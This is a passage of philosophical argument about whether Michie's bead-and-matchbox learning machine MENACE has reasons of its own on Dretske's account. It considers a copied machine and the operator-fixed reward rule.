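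A further objection is that somebody could count the beads in MENACE's 287 boxes after a few hundred games and fill a second set of boxes to match. The two machines would make any given move with the same probability, but only the original would have learned anything. On a strict reading of Dretske, the original has reasons of its own and the copy has none until it has played some games. A defender could reply that the original's wins also explain why the copy contains those beads, since a person matched them to the original's. But if reasons can pass from a machine to its copy, Dretske has a weaker case for denying them to a bird that inherits a useful instinct.

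Someone who thinks the strategy is Michie's could accept all this and still point to the rewards. Michie decided that a win would add three beads, so even if MENACE acquired its own reasons for playing in the centre, its reason for wanting to win came from him. People don't choose everything that rewards them either, since nobody decides to find sickness unpleasant. But a person who learned chess to please her father can later stop caring what he thinks and play for another reason. The results of MENACE's games can change any of its moves but not the rule by which the operator hands out beads.
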